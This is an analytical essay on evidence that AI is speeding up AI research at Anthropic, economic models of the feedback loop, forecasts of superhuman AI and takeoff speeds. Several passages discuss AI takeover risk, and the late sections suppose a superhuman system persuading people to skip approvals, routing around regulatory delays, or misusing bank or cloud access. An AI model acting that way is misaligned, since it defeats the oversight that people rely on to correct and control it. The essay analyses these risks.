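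Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw early signs that it might soon. The feedback loop therefore existed in October, but it still depended on people.

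Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR disclosed that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping its competitors go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which anyone modelling the feedback loop needs most. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed that person's work.

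Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a redaction can matter. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have guessed 1.3 from this, but Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

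In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Models that only the staff can use

METR's data included models that Anthropic had never released. To put these on the same timeline as the public ones, METR could use the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees.

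The internal models change the shape of the trend. Suppose the scores of a laboratory's public models rise by one point a month, jump by five points in April, and then rise by one point a month again. The scores lie on two parallel lines, so an outsider would conclude that the rate of progress hadn't changed. The laboratory then reveals that a model its staff used in August was three points above the upper line and that one from October was six points above it, so a single step no longer fits the data.

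Anthropic's case is similar. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, and the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. However, a second step soon after the first would look much like a faster rate for a few months, and nobody outside Anthropic has published tests of these models. The evidence for acceleration will be much stronger if the trend continues through 2027.

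Customers also fall further behind when progress speeds up, because the laboratories' staff use new models before release. If the delay stays at six months while the pace of progress doubles, the staff are ahead by what used to be a year of progress. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that the companies run their models with vastly more computing power than any customer can, so even the same model can do more inside the laboratory than outside.

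### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, the researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on things other than their labour.

Like Davidson, Cotra starts from effective compute (training compute times the quality of the algorithms). Suppose each normally provides half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, better algorithms have to provide all of the extra growth, so they must improve three times as fast:

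old pace = ½ (training compute) + ½ (algorithms) = 1

new pace = ½ (training compute) + 3 × ½ (algorithms) = 2

If algorithms normally provide two thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

Better algorithms in turn require both labour, to think of ideas and write the code, and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and combines them in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

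speed of algorithmic progress = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives Cotra's range of four to nine.

The last step is to account for problems getting harder. Before AI helped much, Anthropic hired more people and bought more chips each year, which was enough to keep progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before, which at first takes 6.25 times the labour, and each year's worth of ordinary progress makes the next advance 40% harder. After six months the laboratory is nine months ahead of its old schedule, its problems are 29% harder than they would have been, and it needs about 10 times the labour to maintain the faster pace. After a year it needs about 17 times the labour.

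Cotra's own figure for today is also about 10, though it could be much too high or too low. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

The result depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. The table varies only that assumption and leaves out the allowance for harder problems.

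| Weight of labour | Labour needed if algorithms improve twice as fast | Labour needed if algorithms improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 39 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

The weight of 0.55 comes from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Karthik Tadepalli uses the same weight in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) to challenge another of Cotra's assumptions. He argues that if AI makes researchers several times as productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them several times as much computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast without a sixfold gain in labour.

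Tadepalli concludes that on this account AI is responsible for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

A laboratory can run more experiments without using more computing power to train its main models, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter. But Tadepalli hasn't shown that Anthropic did this. Chips are expensive, and any chip used for experiments could have served customers instead. If Anthropic could expand its experiments only slightly, Cotra's figure for labour is closer to the truth. If it expanded them a great deal, the speed-up depends on a chip supply that can't keep growing so fast.

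Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. This seems consistent with METR's central estimate but not with the lower part of its range.

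### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had approached the problem from the other end in July, four months before the assessment. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what this meant for research as a whole. If coding and everything else a researcher does are equally important, and AI helps only with the coding, then:

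research output per person = 8^½ × 1^½ ≈ 2.8

Every model Kwa tried gave a figure above two, assuming that a line of new code is as good as a line of old code.

The increase is also evidence against the tightest kind of bottleneck, in which each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, they could do only twice as much of the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Researchers actually produced eight times as much, so either code can partly replace other work, for example by letting people test an idea they would once have debated, or much of the code has little value.

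The second possibility is serious because AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people use it to build things they wouldn't have bothered with before. If half of the increase is wordiness, the eightfold gain is really fourfold, and research output doubles. If half of the remaining code is also barely useful, research output rises by only about 40%. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

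Even the full 2.8 would not explain a doubling in the speed of overall progress, because in Cotra's model it would make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Part of the difference may be real speedup that Kwa's figure misses, since it stops in June and leaves out help with reading, planning or analysing results. Some may also come from extra experiment compute, as Tadepalli suspects.

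The staff's impressions are closer to Cotra's tenfold figure. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since developers in its first trial had believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. Respondents to a wider METR survey in the spring expected AI to multiply the value of their work by only 2.5 by March 2027, but few of them would have had access to anything like Anthropic's internal models.

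Careful outsiders have nevertheless had to raise their estimates several times. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 by the time of writing. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a claimed fourfold gain very unlikely, taking it to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passed. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

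### When each improvement pays for the next

AI can double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. Economists usually model research with an equation of this kind:

g = c · L^α · K^(1−α) / A^β

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, g is its growth rate, and c is a constant. L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the computing power available for experiments. The weight α is the importance of labour relative to experiments, and β is how quickly the problems get harder. Each time A doubles, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work.

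While people do the research, L grows only as fast as the laboratory can hire. Once AI does it, L also depends on A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers. Those researchers then improve the algorithms further. Suppose that each doubling of A doubles L, and that labour and experiments matter equally. When A doubles, research effort also doubles if computing power does, but rises by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, if computing power stays fixed. The table shows how many months each doubling of A would take if the first took a year.

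| How much harder each doubling makes the next | Computing power | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Doubles each time | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2 times | Doubles each time | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.6 times | Fixed | 12 | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| 1.2 times | Fixed | 12 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The loop speeds up only if each doubling adds more research effort than difficulty. If each doubling makes problems 1.6 times as hard, progress accelerates when computing power keeps pace and slows down when computing power is fixed. Because a laboratory can copy its software in minutes but can't copy a chip factory, the results for fixed computing power are the ones that matter for a very fast takeoff. A real laboratory would be in between, because it would keep buying chips.

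The result also depends heavily on how much research labour each improvement adds. If doubling A quadrupled L instead of doubling it, because the new AI researchers were both more numerous and more capable, the effort would double even with fixed computing power, and the third row would look like the first.

METR's assessment changed Tom Davidson's mind most about whether AI research can speed itself up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: from better AI to more research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to better AI. Davidson found the first link much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large rise in labour. He raised his estimate of the last link only a little.

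Fixed computing power weakens the middle link. Davidson thinks METR's finding rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would stop extra labour from helping much at all, since progress had already roughly doubled without such a shortage. He still considers it plausible that a shortage will limit progress later. Some new algorithms may also show their value only in training runs larger than any before, and cleverer researchers can't substitute for those runs.

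His reasoning about the middle link assumes that labour has accelerated while computing power hasn't. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly expanded its experiments, the doubling shows much less about what labour can achieve alone. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a laboratory that plans to buy many more chips would see no bottleneck either, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of this point.

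Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable. He also expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the loop then failed to accelerate. In the table's third row, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first several would still shock people outside the laboratories if doublings had taken three years each when humans did the research.

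### The argument that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam (2026) published the most detailed sceptical case, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he calculates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that each further advance takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace.

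In Fermi's reactor, a chain reaction sustains itself once the multiplication factor k reaches 1. Naam's estimate corresponds to a k of 0.1 to 0.2, at which a laboratory would make only 11% to 25% more improvements with AI than without it. METR's central estimates imply that AI adds about 60%, for a k of roughly 0.4. The conversion to k is rough, but it suggests that the loop was stronger in October than Naam had calculated and still well short of sustaining itself.

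Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment has considerably weakened that claim but not refuted it, because some of METR's methods give a figure as low as 1.1. Naam's claim about diminishing returns has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated in November that ideas are getting harder to find. Nobody in the dispute denies this, and Cotra's tenfold figure depends on it. The disagreement is over whether the problems get harder faster than AI adds research effort, which is how the second and third rows of the table differ from the other two.

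Two other sceptical arguments predate the assessment. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, wrote in March that AI was abruptly transforming engineering and research jobs and would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. In September, Narayanan responded to an Anthropic chart on how much of the company's work AI could do, and warned against equating task automation with faster progress. He pointed to programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers.

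He expects the same in research. AI can do any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people will do the hard-to-define work in between, which will set the pace. He also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if every researcher gets ideas from the same few models and those ideas become more alike.

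METR measured how quickly the models improved, not how many tasks AI had taken over, so automating tasks at Anthropic does seem to have sped up progress, at least on work that someone can grade. METR's evidence doesn't show that people have stopped being the bottleneck, and a shortage of original ideas might take years to appear in benchmark scores.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics may not show that such bottlenecks can vanish suddenly in AI research. A failed proof costs almost nothing, while testing an idea about AI often requires an expensive experiment, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Much of AI research probably falls between these extremes, with thousands of cheap tests that AI can run by itself and a few enormous ones that it has to wait for.

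The next year should give clearer evidence about which of these views is right. In Cotra's model, AI has to add more and more labour just to hold progress at twice its old rate. If internal models keep improving and the rate of progress stays the same, problems are getting harder about as fast as AI is improving, much as Naam expects. If the rate climbs to three or four times the old one while computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, AI research is probably speeding itself up. To distinguish this from the effect of a larger chip budget, outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments.

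## How soon transformative AI could appear

How soon AI could transform the world depends on when someone builds a superhuman system and how long that system takes to change life outside the laboratory. If a laboratory built one in 2028, daily life could still look much the same in 2035, or factories and armies could be unrecognisable within a year. Weaker AI could also transform the economy if it spread widely enough, but most current forecasts concern superhuman systems.

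### Why ordinary products make a poor clock

Most people can judge AI only by the products they use, and those trail the frontier. Measured in time horizons, the frontier's lead over ordinary use is:

lead = 2^(adoption lag / doubling time)

With an adoption lag of 12 months, if time horizons double every seven months, the best models can finish tasks about 3.3 times as long as the models in ordinary use can. If time horizons double every four months, the best models can finish tasks 8 times as long.

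| Adoption lag | Lead if horizons double every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 256 |

These figures are only an illustration, because the lag varies from user to user. A programmer might try a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital might wait for years.

A law office whose AI assistant finishes half of its one-hour jobs can't tell from this whether the length of job AI can handle is doubling every seven months or every four. The best existing model might manage a job of a little over three hours in the first case, or one that fills a working day in the second. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four today, the office wouldn't notice for another year, because the models it would adopt during that year already exist. By the end of the year, the best model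 could handle jobs 8 times as long as the office's assistant could, up from 3.3 times.

Economic statistics reflect AI progress even more slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but most also expected much weaker models than the ones that arrived. It would have been badly wrong to infer from the lack of a large economic effect that AI was barely improving.

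### What current forecasts put a date on

A prediction that AI will "arrive" in 2028 could mean any of several events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between when a system gains certain abilities, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group defines this as an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be better than the best human experts at virtually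 all tasks, which would make it a superhuman system in the full sense.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot in one year. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large shift in November came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive of its August forecasts, that had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

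The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
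| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulated histories that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because several of these methods rely on evidence from one company. The February date is also fragile, because the forecasters got it by discarding every simulated history in which AI wasn't yet speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, that removed more than 96% of them. The few that remain are the best guide to 2027 if METR's figure is right, but if it is too high, the forecasters discarded the realistic histories and kept the most extreme ones.

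When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one, the bottom of METR's range. If AI supplied 80% of that acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2. That would match the group's figure for May, so AI's contribution might not have grown since the spring.

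Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nobody had come close by the end of 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that experts were saying superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and Christiano

Kokotajlo and Erdil, whom Patel interviewed together in late November, disagree mainly about how likely it is that a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep improving its AI through better software alone, making about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of that at 10% to 20% over the next three years, because he finds the evidence too thin to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

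Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that laboratories will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects the remaining weaknesses of today's models, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly soon afterward. Erdil's median is 2040 because he does not expect the software loop that Kokotajlo's early date depends on, so an average of the two dates would reflect neither man's expectations.

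Erdil's views have also changed. In an earlier appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave timelines of 2045 or later and didn't consider an intelligence explosion plausible, although he did expect explosive economic growth. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and AI that can control a robot folding laundry at about human speed. These predictions are easier to check than his median.

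Christiano's change of tone is more surprising, because he made the main argument for smooth progress. According to Mowshowitz, he said in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was predicting when humans could lose control, which could happen before most people had noticed any change in the economy. A takeover in 2027 would leave no time for world output to double over four years first, so he is now warning of something much more abrupt than the slow takeoff he described in 2018.

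| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than a laboratory's human researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI better than a laboratory's human researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that yields AI more able than any expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
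| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI more able than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months, high risk within three years |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

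Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast. Models reached 53% at the end of 2025.

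Todd attributes the errors partly to doubting that the faster trend after 2024 would last. Many of the forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which continued. Todd had also misread low scores. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has gained two points in a year may be about to gain ten.

Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large error was on a cybersecurity test, where models scored 82% against a forecast of 62%.

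The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred on most measures, though its forecasts were closer than nearly everyone else's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push these dates back, and automated research to bring them forward.

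This forecasting record is a good reason to distrust anyone who expects AI progress to slow soon without explaining why. It is a weaker reason to move today's forecasts earlier again, because people like Todd and Erdil have already corrected for their earlier mistakes. None of the scored questions covered an intelligence explosion. Forecasters who extended the steeper trend did well, but their success doesn't show whether progress will accelerate beyond it in 2027. Cautious forecasts about jobs and GDP were also right.

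### Years of progress in one year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring how fast a superhuman system would change the world by how much it would speed up progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar things over the last 20 years or so. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work from mid-2028.

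People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend some months improving itself, during which physical technology would barely change. Then, within months or even days, it would produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI must also automate the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, before the feedback loop of AI improving AI gets going. The world would then take years to become unrecognisable, and people would see the first physical signs before AI could do all of science. A third possibility is that there is no takeoff, and AI makes research modestly faster or just keeps it from slowing down as problems get harder.

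The table shows what some possible answers would mean if full automation came in mid-2028. The second column uses half a century of progress as a rough proxy for a transformed world.

| Years of progress per calendar year | When half a century of progress is complete | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2078 | 6 months |
| 2 | 2053 | 1 year |
| 10 | 2033 | 5 years |
| 100 | Around the start of 2029 | 50 years |

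The date when AI automates research matters a great deal in the bottom row but hardly at all in the top one. With two years of progress per calendar year, building the system three years later moves the transformation from 2053 to 2056. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress in a decade, which matches the row for 10.

Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but don't worry much about it are assuming something close to the top row. The term "human-level AI" can also mislead, because those who expect it within a year or two often mean a weaker version, and the path from there to a far superhuman system looks long to them.

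### Experiments, factories, energy and law

Reaching ten on Cotra's measure requires speeding up physical and regulatory work as well as thinking. A new battery might take ten years, with four for design and analysis, three for testing, two for building the factory and one for permits. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the battery would still take six years, and progress would be 1.7 times as fast. Finishing in one year would also require doing the testing, building and permitting in one sixth of the usual time.

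Energy and factories are the hardest limits on the most extreme forecasts. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, question the common claim that the world will have nanotechnology, near-light-speed spacecraft and Dyson swarms (clouds of solar collectors around the sun) a few years after AI automates AI research. They want people to think harder about what building a Dyson swarm would take.

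The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so capturing all of it would take about 44 doublings of today's energy supply. If industry doubled its capacity every year, which no large economy has ever done, that would take 44 years. To finish in four years, it would have to double about once a month. Machines that copy themselves might conceivably do that, but someone has to show how they would mine, refine and assemble the material that quickly. A far smaller change would still be transformative. Ten doublings, at one a year, would multiply the energy supply by about 1,000 in a decade.

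Experiments set a different kind of limit, because a clever system needs fewer of them. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, studied how much this helps. In a simulation by Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, an agent looks for improvements by testing one idea after another. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it spots the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random, and r is the share of ideas that would work:

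chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β) · r

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superhuman one a β of 0.9. Intelligence affects only which idea the agent tests, not how long the test takes.

| Share of ideas that work | Ordinary agent's success rate | Superhuman agent's success rate | Superhuman agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | None |
| 50% | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
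| 10% | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1% | 11% | 90% | 8.3 times |

When few unknowns remain, almost any test succeeds, so superhuman intelligence gains little. In a simulation where the agents already had most of the knowledge and met no useless decoy ideas, the superhuman agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. After Luuk added three decoys for every real idea, its advantage rose to 7.5 times because the ordinary agent wasted time on the decoys. The superhuman agent needed 13 steps, up from 12.

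Intelligence helps much more when many unknowns remain, but the time tests take then limits progress. To represent physical rather than digital experiments, Luuk made each test take 100 times as long. Even an agent that always chose the best idea then needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital case. A system could therefore develop a material nine times as fast as people and still need years, if people would have needed decades.

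Compulsory approvals shrink the advantage further. In the digital case, they cut the superhuman agent's lead over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the same delay makes up a larger share of the faster agent's total time. For example, suppose people need 86 weeks for a project and a superhuman system needs 10. If regulators add 32 weeks to both, the totals are 118 and 42 weeks, and the lead falls to 2.8 times.

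The model shows the shape of these effects better than their size. The largest possible advantage is one agent's β divided by the other's, so the ninefold ceiling comes from the values Luuk picked. If the ordinary agent were only a tenth as good at choosing as Luuk assumed, the ceiling would be 90. Luuk also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone and the way one result can supply the parts for the next, and says that the simulation isn't an empirical model of deployed AI. Real laboratories can also run many tests at once. If 1,000 ideas each need a week's test, 1,000 robot laboratories could finish in a week, while a single one would need 19 years. Extra laboratories don't help when each test depends on the result of the one before.

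### Whether a superhuman system could get round the limits

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, gives a single answer to arguments about what AI can't do. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make any calculation of those limits irrelevant. People have often been wrong about what machines will never do. But the same answer could be given to any proposed limit, so it doesn't help distinguish real limits from imagined ones. It is more useful when its supporters explain how AI would overcome a particular limit.

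Luuk discusses several ways a superhuman system might avoid or shorten the delays caused by experiments and approvals. It might rely on existing knowledge, combining published results that nobody had put together. It might work entirely in software, where a test takes seconds. It might persuade people to skip an approval, or run automated laboratories day and night. Bostrom suggested that it might infer a great deal from very little evidence and so need few experiments.

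Luuk replies to Bostrom that theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists didn't detect it until 2012. Luuk also doubts that Archimedes, however brilliant, could have discovered relativity without the mathematics and measurements of the next 2,000 years. Both examples show that intelligence can't replace missing evidence, but not how much evidence is missing today. Archimedes had a small library, whereas a superhuman system would start with centuries of data, more than any person could read, and might need only a few decisive experiments.

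A system pursuing a particular result could also choose the route with the fewest delays. If a new drug needs years of trials, it could work on software, chip designs or a material that needs no licence. Delays therefore matter most for goals that people have set in advance, such as curing a given disease, and least for goals that leave the means open. Legal delays also depend on who is acting. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to wait for the regulator, but a government at war can waive its own rules. Physical delays such as pouring concrete or growing cells affect everyone, though better designs can shorten some of them.

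Great harm doesn't require an intelligence explosion, or even superhuman intelligence. Luuk points out that an agent with wide access and good instructions can have large effects without understanding much, just as some rulers of ordinary ability have had large effects after inheriting an autocratic state. An AI system that controls bank transfers or a company's cloud computers can do damage faster than anybody can intervene. Criminals could also use a model that merely follows known methods, cheaply and around the clock. Someone who accepts Erdil's odds and Luuk's delays could therefore still expect a disaster in the 2020s. Such a disaster would depend on what people had connected to AI, and its date couldn't be predicted from forecasts of superhuman systems or from Cotra's yardstick.

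### How much warning ordinary products would give

Suppose customers begin to worry when a product in ordinary use reaches roughly human level. Their warning depends on three lengths of time:

warning before a superhuman system exists = length of takeoff − adoption lag

warning before the world is transformed = length of takeoff − adoption lag + time to take effect

The table applies this to the three positions. The three-year takeoff is the median from Davidson's 2023 model, and the other figures are guesses chosen to illustrate each view.

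| Position | Takeoff | Adoption lag | Time to take effect | Warning before a superhuman system exists | Warning before the world is transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps in use | 10 years | 5 years | 20 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| Smooth but very fast | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| Abrupt jump | 3 months | 1 year | 3 months | None | None |

Slow adoption gives society decades to adjust to the effects of AI, but it also keeps people from seeing what the best models can already do. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor focus mostly on the effects, so they can expect AI to transform the world eventually without seeing an emergency.

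In the smooth but very fast case, takeoff typically lasts about two years, but the range is wide. Davidson's model gave a 25% chance that it would last less than a year. If customers adopt AI a year after it is developed, they would get no warning in those cases, because a superhuman system would exist before they had begun to use AI of roughly human level. Laboratories would also shorten the warning if they kept their last few models to themselves, because that would lengthen the adoption lag just when takeoff is fastest.

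In the abrupt case, the superhuman system would exist nine months before ordinary products reached human level, and would have transformed the world six months before those products reached that level. The law office's last update before the transformation would be another modest improvement. Physical signs would also come too late, because in Cotra's picture of a fast takeoff, technology outside the laboratories barely changes until the software explosion is over.

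If a government needs 18 months to pass a law and hire people to enforce it, five years' notice is plenty and two years leaves six months to spare. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act on the risk that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. A government that watched the laboratories' internal tests instead of their products would regain most of the time lost to the adoption lag. Its notice would rise from two years to almost three in the smooth but very fast case, and from nothing to a few months in the abrupt case.
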